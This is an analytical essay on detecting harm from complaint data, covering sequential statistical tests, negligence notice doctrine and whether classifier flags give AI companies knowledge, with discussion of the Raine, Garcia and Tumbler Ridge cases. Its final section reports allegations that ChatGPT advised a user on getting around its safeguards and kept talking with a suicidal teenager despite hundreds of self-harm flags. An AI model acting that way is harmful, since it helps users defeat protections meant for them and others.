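For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real fault, the limits are about 18 (0.90/0.05) and 0.11 (0.10/0.95). If the fault is real, the test ends after about 19 days on average. A single test with the same error rates would need about 35 days of complaints. (The three-standard-deviation rule is much stricter about false alarms, so its 36 days are not comparable.)

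Step 1 is the weak point, because nobody knows in advance how large an increase to look for. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes how the researchers who built a monitoring system for the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that links vaccination records to later diagnoses, ran into this problem. They tested a new childhood vaccine for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling, and reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

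Suppose doctors would normally see 200 cases of some illness and they see 240. That count is about 43 times as probable under a 20% increase as under no increase, so a test for a 20% increase would signal. But a doubling would produce about 400 cases, so 240 is far more probable under no increase than under a doubling, and a test for a doubling would clear the vaccine.

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, removed the need to choose a size of increase in advance. In his *maximised* version, MaxSPRT, the alternative hypothesis is that the risk has increased by any amount. At each look, the analyst finds the size of increase that best fits the data so far and calculates the ratio for that size. Always using the best fit favours the alternative, so the threshold has to be higher. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu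 and colleagues, 2022) explains one way to set it. Before monitoring starts, a computer simulates the whole series of planned looks many times with no increase in risk, and records the highest ratio in each run. The analyst then picks the threshold that only 5% of the runs exceed.

The Datalink has monitored new vaccines in this way since the mid-2000s, often every week. Its researchers found, for example, that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with two separate injections, and health officials changed their advice. Silva and Kulldorff compared different schedules and concluded that analysts should test whenever new data arrive instead of waiting for more to accumulate.

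*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied MaxSPRT month by month to past insurance records. For myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, the test would have signalled on September 30, 2021, after 11 cases among adults under 40 who had received a first dose of an mRNA vaccine. The usual rate would have produced one or two. The Korean authorities recognised the link five and a half months later, on March 14, 2022. In practice, the test would probably have saved less time, because insurance records can take three to six months to become available and reports from abroad had already led Korean doctors to look for myocarditis.

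MaxSPRT corrects for repeated looks but not for a wrong baseline. Schuemie and colleagues tried it on 93 conditions that experts did not believe the 2009 swine flu vaccine could cause, such as a bruised toe, so any signal was false. With nine monthly looks and the previous year's rates as the baseline, an ordinary test gave false signals for 28% of the conditions instead of the intended 5%. MaxSPRT alone reduced this to 18.3%. The rate fell to 5.4% only when the researchers also used the 93 conditions to estimate the bias in their baseline. Comparing patients with themselves at other times gave 4.3% without any correction. An AI company could try something similar with complaints that a model update could not have affected, such as those about billing. If these rise along with other complaints, the update is probably not the cause.

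Sequential tests can fail in other ways too:

- **Early users may be unusual.** Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review by Pfizer researchers, cite a shingles vaccine that at first appeared to raise the risk of a nerve disorder fivefold. The increase did not last.
- **Old data may change.** *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most of these methods assume that data already tested will stay the same, but hospitals and insurers revise their records.
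- **Real harms may be too rare.** In a retrospective trial on the records of about eight million people, which *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes, MaxSPRT picked up the known harms of four drugs out of five.

The Datalink records when each person was vaccinated and what they were later diagnosed with, whether or not anyone blamed the vaccine, so it does not depend on what fraction of cases people report. AI companies mostly lack this advantage, because their logs usually record how people used the system but not what happened to them afterwards.

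### Finding the group that a system harms

Dai and colleagues propose a test that needs only reports. It identifies groups that make up a larger share of the reports than of the people who deal with the system. If women aged 25 to 34 are 10% of a lender's applicants but 18% of those who complain, their share of complainants is 1.8 times their share of applicants.

That could mean that the lender harms them more often, or only that they complain more readily. The two explanations multiply:

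over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, and relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. The test assumes that no group's relative reporting exceeds some limit b. If a group is over-represented in the reports by a factor of at least β, its relative risk must then be at least β/b. In the paper's example, b is 1.25 and β is 1.75, so the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

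The number of reports needed to recognise a harm is the same whether 50% or 1% of cases are reported, as long as that fraction doesn't differ too much between groups. A low fraction still delays recognition because the reports arrive more slowly, and each report stands for more harm.

Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate a group's absolute rate of harm, but this requires stronger assumptions about how often harmed and unharmed people report. Suppose a group's unharmed members report as often as the average person and its harmed members report twice as often. If the group is over-represented among reports by a factor of 1.5, at least half of its members have been harmed.

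The test runs after every report and for every group at once, which gives it many chances to flag a group wrongly. The researchers tried three versions, each meant to keep the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group below 10%. Two of them compare the number of reports from a group with a rising threshold. The "strict" version always guarantees the 10% limit, while the "approximate" version has a lower threshold but guarantees the limit only for large numbers of reports. The third version works like a series of bets that the next report will come from the group. If the group is not over-represented, the bets should not make money on average, so a large profit is evidence that it is. With 29 groups, the test flags a group when the stake on it has grown 290-fold.

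The vaccine data were real reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order in which a US government database received them. The 29 groups were defined by age and sex. All three versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The betting version would have flagged them as over-represented by more than a factor of two on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports. It would have flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports.

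The researchers had no database of mortgage complaints, so they simulated one from 2019 US loan applications. They counted an applicant as harmed if a lender refused them a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Applicants were in 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age. In one simulation, financially healthier applicants were more likely to report a refusal. In another, everyone who was refused reported it, and in a third, the financially weakest applicants were the most likely to report. The table shows the first simulation.

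| Data | Over-representation tested (β) | Approximate count | Strict count | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, men aged 18–29 | 2.0 | 34 reports | 69 | 61 |
| Vaccine, men aged 18–29 | 3.0 | 70 | 111 | 80 |
| Mortgages, first group flagged | 1.2 | 85 | 2,002 | 638 |
| Mortgages, first group flagged | 1.8 | 4,959 | None within 40,000 | 16,425 |

The vaccine result is impressive, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that published case studies could have prompted the same search in early 2021. Harm was harder to detect in the mortgage case because the groups were smaller and the differences between them less extreme. The mortgage simulation also used a generous reporting rate, with 90% of harmed applicants complaining. If everyone were a hundred times less likely to report, the betting test would still need about 638 reports, but collecting them would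 take a hundred times as many refusals.

The groups that the betting test flagged in the mortgage data were harmed more often, by a factor of at least 1.65 on average, even when the wrong people were reporting. The approximate count was less reliable. When the financially weakest applicants reported most and β was 1.6, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, so its members were harmed barely more often than anyone else.

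Differences in how readily groups report harm can hide a real problem as well as produce false flags. A group that suffers harm twice as often as average but reports it half as readily will make up its normal share of the reports, so the test will not flag it. People who distrust the company, or who do not know that an AI system was involved, could easily be such a group.

The method also requires defining the groups in advance and knowing each group's share of the people affected. The groups need not be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest using medicine batches as groups, which would help to find a badly made batch. An AI provider could use model versions or server types in the same way. If two groups are equally harmed, the test tends to find the larger one first. If a fault harms every group equally, no group is over-represented, and the company has to find the fault from its total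 number of complaints.

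## What counts as notice in negligence law

A company that waits for enough complaints to recognise a fault keeps causing harm in the meantime. Whether it has to pay for that harm in a negligence claim often depends on *notice*, which means knowledge of the danger that the company actually has or that the law attributes to it. Much of the American law on notice comes from cases about people who slipped in shops and stations. These cases are simple examples of detection latency, because something dangerous lay on the floor for an unknown time before anyone responsible saw it.

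A party has *actual notice* when it actually knows of the danger, as a shop does once a cashier sees a puddle. It has *constructive notice* when reasonable care would have revealed the danger, so the law treats it as knowing. For example, a shop has constructive notice of a puddle nobody saw if an employee checking the aisle as often as reasonable care requires would almost certainly have seen it. *Inquiry notice* arises from a suspicious fact. If a cashier hears a bottle smash but doesn't check the aisle, the law treats the shop as knowing what checking would have shown. Lawyers use this term mainly in disputes about land titles and deadlines for suing. In a negligence case, the same facts usually serve as evidence of constructive notice.

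*Foreseeability* is broader than notice. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would expect harm of that kind. A grocer can foresee that customers will spill milk without having notice of a particular spill. Similarly, a provider can foresee that its chatbot will sometimes give bad medical advice long before it has notice of any particular fault. Negligence always requires foreseeable harm, and when the complaint is that someone failed to remove a particular hazard, courts usually require notice as well.

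### Dating a banana skin

In *Goddard v. Boston & Maine Railroad*, Chief Justice Holmes (1901) rejected a claim by a plaintiff who had slipped on a banana skin. A passenger leaving the train might have dropped it less than a minute earlier, in which case the railroad would have had no real chance to find it.

Ten years later the same court reached the opposite result. Helen Anjou was following an employee towards the stairs of a platform in Boston when she slipped on a banana skin. Nobody had seen it before she fell, but witnesses described it as dry, gritty, flattened and completely black. Justice Rugg (1911), in *Anjou v. Boston Elevated Railway Co*, held that a jury could infer from its condition that it had been there for a considerable time. The company's employees had a duty to look for such things and clear them away, and would have found this one if they had done so. Anjou received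 $1,250.

However, a banana skin's colour is weak evidence of how long it has been on the floor, because a skin that was already black when someone dropped it would look much the same as one that turned black there. In a later case about a dry, black banana skin on a stairway, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (1927) found no evidence of negligence, because a stranger might have dropped it a moment before.

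In *Gordon v. American Museum of Natural History* (1986), a man slipped on the museum's front steps and, while in mid-air, saw a piece of white, waxy paper next to his foot. A jury found the museum liable, but the New York Court of Appeals dismissed the claim. It held that for constructive notice a defect must be "visible and apparent" and must exist long enough before the accident for employees to discover and remedy it. Nobody had noticed the paper earlier, and the man did not describe it as dirty or worn, so it could have landed there seconds before he did. He had seen other papers elsewhere on the steps about ten minutes before his fall, but this did not give the museum notice of the one he slipped on. A general awareness that there might be litter made the hazard foreseeable but did not amount to notice of it.

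The law usually treats a hazard as known once it has been present long enough for a reasonable inspection to find it and for the owner to deal with it. But a claimant does not have to prove notice if the shop itself caused the substance to be on the floor, according to Justice Ireland's summary of the traditional law in *Sheehan v. Roche Bros. Supermarkets, Inc* (2007). The man on the museum steps raised a similar argument too late, because nobody had put it to the jury.

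Many software faults would fall under this exception if courts applied it to software. When a provider's own update introduces a fault, an injured user can argue that the provider tested the update carelessly, without having to prove that anyone knew about the fault. Notice matters more if the user also claims that the provider should have found and stopped the fault sooner. It also matters when a fault begins outside the company, for example because customers start sending a new kind of data.

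### Missed inspections

*Ortega v. Kmart Corp* (Justice Chin, 2001) held that if a shop has not inspected within a reasonable time, a jury may infer that a hazard lasted long enough for the shop to find it. Richard Ortega had slipped on a puddle of milk in a Kmart in California and torn ligaments in his knee. He could not say whether the milk was fresh or warm, or how long it had been there. Kmart kept no written inspection records. Its former manager testified that an employee usually walked the aisle every 15 to 30 minutes, but admitted that the milk could have been on the floor for two hours. Ortega kept his award of $47,200.

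The idea came from a 1959 case, described by Chin, in which a customer slipped on a spool of thread. The clerk responsible for that part of the shop had taken a 20-minute coffee break without asking anyone to cover for her. Nobody knew when the spool had fallen, but if it fell during her break, it would have gone unseen. The court therefore asked whether 20 minutes was a reasonable interval between checks. That question is much easier to answer, because the shop chooses the interval, while neither side can prove how long the spool had been on the floor.

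Kmart objected that this could make a shop pay for an accident it did not cause. Even if employees neglect an aisle all day, a customer may spill the milk one minute before someone slips on it, and then an inspection would probably have made no difference. This problem is less serious the longer it has been since the last inspection. Suppose a careful shop checks every 30 minutes, this one has not checked for two hours, and the spill was equally likely at any moment in those two hours. Then there is a 75% chance that the milk had been there for more than 30 minutes. If the shop had last checked 40 minutes earlier, the chance would be 25%. Chin's rule allows the jury to draw the inference but does not require it.

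California's standard jury instructions now include the rule, as reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. 1011. Constructive Notice Regarding Dangerous Conditions on Property* (2003). The rule sets no fixed time limit for discovering a hazard. A self-service grocery may have to check more often than other shops, but an owner does not have to find what a reasonable inspection would miss. Claimants still lose for lack of notice, as when the Ninth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, found that a customer suing Walmart under California law had not produced enough evidence that the company knew or should have known of the hazard.

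An AI company's logs often record when a fault first appeared, which was the hard question in these cases. The parties are then more likely to dispute how often the company should have checked the logs, and whether a fault can be "visible and apparent" in millions of records that no person could read in full.

### Hazards that come with the business

Some businesses repeatedly create the same hazard, such as food dropped on a supermarket floor. Sheehan slipped on a grape in a Massachusetts supermarket. He lost in the lower court because he could not show how long the grape had been there, but the state's highest court revived his claim by adopting the *mode-of-operation* rule. Under this rule, the owner had notice of the risk because it chose to sell grapes in bags that customers could easily open, and customers who serve themselves predictably drop things.

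A claimant under this rule does not need to prove that the shop knew, or should have known, about the particular grape, but must still prove that the shop failed to take reasonable precautions against hazards of that kind. Ireland maintains that the notice requirement survives and that a foreseeable hazard satisfies it, but in practice the rule drops the requirement. Ireland justifies the rule mainly on the ground that an injured customer often cannot gather evidence straight away, while the shop can question witnesses and examine the floor.

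Several other states had gone further by then, presuming negligence once a customer slipped and requiring the shop to prove it had been careful. But Ireland also counted 22 states that kept the traditional rule. Maine's highest court had overstated the effect of the mode-of-operation rule when it complained that the rule would make shops "absolute insurers" of their customers' safety, since a shop that takes reasonable precautions still wins.

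Massachusetts has also kept its rule narrow. In *Sarkisian v. Concept Restaurants* (2015), the court extended it beyond self-service shops to a nightclub that sold drinks in plastic cups beside a crowded, dimly lit dance floor, which people had to cross to reach the lounge. But in *Raheb v. Delaware North Companies, Inc.* (2024), Judge Lynch refused to apply the rule to a hockey fan who slipped on spilled beer at a Boston arena. Video showed that another fan had spilled the beer five or six seconds earlier. A cleaner had testified that customers caused a lot of spills, and the arena had recorded at least 14 slips and falls in three years. The fan still lost, because any arena that sells drinks will have some spills, and even frequent spills are not enough unless they result from a particular way the business operates.

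These cases concern floors, so courts could apply them to AI only by analogy. Releasing a language model is like selling beer at a hockey game in that all models make mistakes. Letting a model send payments without a human check is closer to selling drinks on a dark dance floor, because the company has chosen a particular arrangement in which ordinary mistakes cause losses.

### The rule on dogs

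The mode-of-operation rule moves a duty to a time before anyone could know of the particular hazard. Under the traditional rule on dogs, once an owner knows or should know that a dog has a dangerous tendency, they are *strictly* liable for the harm that follows, which means they must pay however careful they were.

This rule does not require an earlier bite, though people sometimes call it the "one free bite" rule because an earlier attack is the obvious way to prove what the owner knew. In *Flanders v. Goodfellow*, a dog bit a postal carrier in the shoulder, and its owners said they had never seen it behave aggressively. Two other postal workers swore that it used to snarl, bare its teeth and slam into the windows when they delivered mail, so loudly that anyone at home would have known. Neither had reported it. The lower courts dismissed the claim, but Judge Halligan (2025), writing for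 New York's highest court, found enough evidence of constructive knowledge for a trial.

The court also overruled a 2006 decision that had barred negligence claims against the owners of domestic animals. Under that decision, owners who didn't know, and had no reason to know, that their animal had a dangerous tendency were generally not liable, even if they carelessly let it hurt someone. Halligan points out that this gave owners little reason to find out what their animals were like. New Yorkers can now bring either kind of claim, or both.

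The dog rule does not apply to software. If it did, a company would be liable for the first harms from a fault only if it had been careless, but after a clear warning it would be liable for every later harm from that fault, even if it had tried hard to fix it.

### What a company knows

A company can know things only through people, so courts have to decide whose knowledge counts. Under the basic principle of *imputation*, which applies in both civil and criminal law, what employees learn in the course of their work counts as the company's knowledge, even if they tell nobody. If a support agent reads a complaint on Monday, the company knows about it on Monday. Lawsuits over chatbots have begun to raise the separate question of whether a classifier's flag has the same effect when no employee has seen it.

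The doctrine of *collective knowledge* goes further by adding together what different employees know. The leading case is a criminal prosecution of the Bank of New England. Federal rules required banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer withdrew more than that by handing one teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports until prosecutors had begun to investigate. At trial, the judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it.

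The bank objected that the jury instruction invited jurors to convict it merely for poor internal communications. Judge Bownes (1987) upheld the instruction in *United States v. Bank of New England*. He reasoned that large companies divide their work and knowledge into small parts, and that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee understood the whole.

The doctrine remains disputed, especially where the law requires a guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let the government combine what separate employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. In the bank's case, the jury convicted the bank but acquitted the customer and the two head tellers tried with it. The bank's conviction may not have needed the doctrine. A former teller testified that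 one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because the man was "a good customer". Imputing that head teller's knowledge to the bank could have been enough.

Negligence law has less need for the doctrine because it does not require any one person to have known all the facts. If an engineer knows about a change to the software and a support agent knows about strange complaints, the jury can ask whether a careful company would have connected the two. The bank offered poor internal communication as a defence to a criminal charge, but in a negligence case it would be evidence against the bank.

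Bownes's opinion also comes close to inquiry notice. Employees suspected that the customer was a bookmaker arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports. Bownes held that the jury could find "flagrant indifference" to the law in their failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. Flagrant indifference is much more serious than carelessness, and a negligence claimant would not have to prove it.

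*Wilful blindness* covers people who avoid learning what they already suspect. It too comes from criminal law, and the US Supreme Court applied it to a civil patent dispute in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied the design. The Court set two requirements:

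- The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
- The defendant must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

The traditional reasoning is that someone who meets both requirements for wilful blindness is just as blameworthy as someone who knows. A reckless person only knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent person should have known of a risk but did not. Jason Rantanen (2011), writing on the day of the decision, thought it might have profound effects well beyond patent law. The effect on ordinary negligence is small, because a claimant who can prove wilful blindness could have won by proving much less. The doctrine is more useful where a rule requires actual knowledge. Evidence that a company avoided the truth may also support punitive damages, which many states reserve for conduct worse than carelessness.

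### Can a duty come before knowledge?

A defendant may reply to all of this that nobody should owe a duty to deal with a danger before they could know about it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can owe a duty to do something only if they are able to do it.
2. Nobody can guard against a danger unless they know about it or could find out.
3. Before a certain date, the company did not know about the danger and could not have found out.
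4. Therefore the company had no duty to guard against the danger before that date.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but negligence law does not fully accept the premise about ability. The law generally holds people to the standard of a reasonable person, even if they cannot meet it. A start-up is not excused for having no staff to read its logs if a careful company would not have offered the service without such staff.

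Whether the company could have found out is a question of fact. Defendants will be tempted to prove only that they did not find out, which is a much weaker claim. *Anjou* and *Ortega* both depend on this difference.

The objection from foreseeability is to the claim that nobody can guard against an unknown danger. A shop can put mats around the grapes without knowing that anyone will drop one today, and a provider can limit what a new model can do before knowing how it will fail. Knowing the kind of danger is enough to take general precautions, including looking for hazards. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that these precautions still depend on knowledge, only of a more general kind. But the argument then covers only dangers that nobody could reasonably have expected even in general terms, which excludes wrong answers from a chatbot.

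Supporters of strict liability agree that a company cannot prevent harm it cannot know about, but they don't think this decides who should pay for it. Someone who keeps a tiger must generally pay for the injuries it causes, however carefully they built the cage. In most US states, a company that sells a product with a manufacturing defect must also pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if the company did nothing wrong. The usual reasons are that whoever profits from a risk should bear its costs, and that the prospect of paying encourages research into dangers nobody yet understands.

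Strictly speaking, this leaves the conclusion intact, because a duty to compensate is different from a duty to prevent. But having no duty to prevent the harm isn't enough for a company to avoid paying for it. The company must also show that the victim, who usually had even less chance of discovering the danger, should bear the loss. Its best argument is the one shops have made, that strict liability turns a business into an insurer. Courts have found this persuasive in cases about wet floors, but it is less persuasive for a company that can spread the cost over millions of users.

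### Forty days of unread logs

Suppose a company offers an AI service that tells parents how much of a liquid medicine to give a child. An update makes it read some weights in pounds as if they were in kilograms, so the dose is about 2.2 times too high. The service answers 10,000 questions a day and makes this mistake in ten of them. The logs record every question and answer, but no one reads them until a hospital calls on day 40. The company fixes the fault that evening, after 400 wrong answers.

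The table shows how many of those answers came after the company had notice under different rules. Only some of those answers would injure a child, and a careful company would need time to make the repair.

| Rule and assumption | Notice from | Wrong answers after notice |
|---|---|---|
| Actual notice | Day 40 | 0 |
| Inquiry notice, if two pharmacists complain on day 15 | Day 15 | 250 |
| Constructive notice, if a careful company would read 3,000 log entries a week | Day 7 | 330 |
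| Constructive notice, if a careful company would check all doses by software every day | Day 1 | 390 |
| Mode of operation, if a court applied it to software | The start | 400 |

If only actual notice counted, the company would be better off never reading its logs. Constructive notice removes that advantage by treating the company as knowing what a reasonable inspection would have found, but the outcome still depends on how much inspection is reasonable. One answer in 1,000 is wrong, so by the rule of three someone would have to read about 3,000 entries for a 95% chance of seeing an error. If reading 100 entries a week counted as reasonable care, five weekly checks would have had only a 39% chance of finding the fault by day 35. A family whose child was injured on day 38 would then struggle to prove their case, because they must show that the missing checks would more likely than not have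 prevented the injury.

The family would argue that 100 entries is far too few for a service that gives doses to children. A simple program that compared each dose with the child's weight and the medicine's safe range would find the fault on the first day. The family's argument seems stronger, because the check would cost little and the possible injury is severe. The company could not use the number of its logs as a defense if software could search them.

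As in *Goddard*, constructive notice would not help the family of a child injured on day 1, before even the daily check. The family would have to argue that the company tested its update carelessly, perhaps by never trying a weight in pounds. They could also use the reasoning in *Sheehan* to argue that a company that lets software set children's doses without an upper limit or a pharmacist's check should expect errors like this one.

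Leaving the logs unread for forty days would not be wilful blindness, because nobody suspected anything. But if a manager heard on day 15 that the doses looked too high, believed the service was probably giving overdoses, and told staff not to open the logs, a court could treat the company as though it had known from that day.

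## Whether an automated flag gives a company knowledge

Nobody read the medicine service's logs for forty days, but many AI companies have software that checks every conversation. A classifier scores each message for categories such as self-harm or violence and flags those that score high, often without any employee seeing the flags. If the user later dies by suicide or kills someone, the company may have had a record of the danger that no employee knew about.

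The law professor Anat Lior writes in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) that it is largely unresolved whether a record of an automated flag amounts to notice. Most lawsuits that raise the question are at an early stage, so much of what is publicly known about them is one side's allegations.

### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose 700 million people use a chatbot every week, and one in a million of them, or 700 people, is planning an attack. If a classifier flags 99% of those 700 and 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 693 correct flags and about 700,000 false ones. Only about one flagged user in 1,000 is planning an attack.

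Reviewing each flagged user for five minutes would take about 58,000 hours a week, the work of nearly 1,500 full-time employees. Even if the reviewers recognised every real plan and cleared 99% of the false alarms, they would report about 7,000 harmless people to the police along with the 693 dangerous ones.

High accuracy does not solve this problem. In this example, a classifier that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9999% of users.

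Flags for distress are more often correct, because distress is more common. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A classifier with the same error rates as before would flag 495,000 of them, and about 41% of all the users it flagged would be at risk. A company therefore has more reason to act on a flag for self-harm than on one for planned violence, even if the classifier is equally good at detecting both.

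Repeated flags on one account are better evidence than a single flag, but they are not independent. Someone writing a crime novel, for example, may set off the classifier every evening for the same innocent reason.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that an automated flag gives a company knowledge. A company knows whatever its human moderators know, and replacing them with software should not reduce what it knows. Companies also rely on automated detection when it serves their interests. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* point out, for example, that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

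But a score is only an estimate. If a flag counted as knowledge, the company in the example would "know" of 700,000 attackers a week, nearly all of them false positives. A company that lowered its threshold to catch more real cases would also gain more knowledge, and with it more potential liability, which would give it a reason to keep the threshold high.

Another answer is that a flag gives the company a duty to investigate, because it puts the company on inquiry notice of whatever a reasonable review would have shown. The company might not have to act on a single score of 30%, but it might need to have someone read the conversation after a month of rising scores.

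But to check a flag, someone has to read private conversations. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside firms review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A company could be sued both for reading conversations and for failing to read them. It could reduce the intrusion by having software examine the whole conversation first and showing an employee only the cases that still look serious.

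The last answer is that only human review gives a company knowledge. A person can tell fiction from a real plan, and the date an employee read the conversation is usually easy to prove. This rule also protects privacy, since it gives companies no reason to read more than they already do. But a company could avoid knowledge by employing no reviewers. The rule would also treat a company as unaware when its software, acting alone, closes an account for planning violence, even though the company can hardly claim it had no idea anything was wrong.

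The duty to look fits negligence law best, because negligence depends on what a careful company would have found out. The choice between the other two answers matters more for claims that require a guilty state of mind, such as aiding and abetting.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that the systems never stopped a conversation.

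Slightly more than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so most of them would have been weak evidence on their own. The increase in flagged messages is stronger evidence, and a simple weekly count would have shown it without anyone deciding what a particular message meant.

The parents also allege that the last image Adam sent, a photograph of a noose, scored 0% for self-harm risk. This supports their claim that the product was badly designed. It fits less well with the idea that a flag gives the company knowledge, because the company would then have known less about the danger at its height than it had earlier. If a flag instead creates a duty to review the conversation, the final score matters much less, because earlier flags should have led a reviewer to read it weeks before.

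The timing of the scores would also matter. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems recorded the scores during the conversations. Scores calculated afterwards with the same software would show only what OpenAI could have found out.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued in its November 2025 reply that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The first argument helps OpenAI on causation and on whether it took care, but it also suggests that the software was repeatedly responding to signs of danger.

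The parents also rely on a more general kind of notice. On August 26, 2025, the day they sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If it knew this before April, the parents can argue that it should have limited long conversations about suicide even if no one had seen Adam's flags.

No court has decided these questions. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death cases against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers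 to lead the plaintiffs' side.

*Gavalas v. Google* raises the same issue over a shorter period. A father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son's suicide, and that Google never restricted the account. Lior thinks this many flags could support a claim that Google had a duty to protect the son.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid the question of whether a flag gave the company knowledge by suing over the product's design. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and rejected the company's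 free speech defence. The free speech ruling was provisional, because Conway only declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

Conway accepted that the company could owe its users a duty of care because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk of harm. That duty would begin with the release, before any message could be flagged. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for her complaints about the ideas the chatbot expressed.

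Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling contains no finding that the app was defective or caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury heard the case. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

Strict liability for a defective design helps a plaintiff because it does not depend on what the company knew about a particular user. But it applies only if the product contributed to the harm. If a killer only described a plan to a chatbot that refused to help, the complaint is that the company told no one, so it matters again whether the flag gave the company knowledge.

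### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg Law that its systems had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months before the attack and that it had banned the account in June 2025 (*OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). The company did not contact the police until after the attack.

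OpenAI said this was because the account did not meet its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", The Standard reports. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

The plaintiffs give a different account of the decision, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's global affairs team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. In the statement quoted, he does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral. That may be the most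 important fact in dispute, because such a recommendation would show that trained staff had recognised the danger.

Seven families sued OpenAI in California in April over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and 30 people who had been there sued on September 2. The government of British Columbia sued on September 21, arguing that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing in part that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

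The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack. *Mother Jones* reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards. In a filing that became public in less redacted form on December 7, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting her chats selectively. The company says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Like the 100 referrals in *Raine*, these numbers show both that a safeguard was working and how many signals the system produced.

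Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa and was disappointed that they offered no "substantial new safety measures". KevinMD's commentary *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026), which recounts this, argues that OpenAI had followed its legal obligations and that governments should decide whether to create a duty to report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. By the end of April, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and that it notifies police of an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Read literally, this is stricter than the threshold it gave for its 2025 decision, which a credible plan could meet without being imminent. The difference may be careless drafting, but it matters in this case because the attack came eight months after the flag.

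The table applies the three answers to these cases. The entries for *Raine* and *Gavalas* assume that the families' allegations are true.

| Account | If a flag is knowledge | If a flag creates a duty to look | If only human review counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | By December 2024 | Between December 2024 and April 2025, depending on how many flags should prompt a review | Never, unless an employee read the chats |
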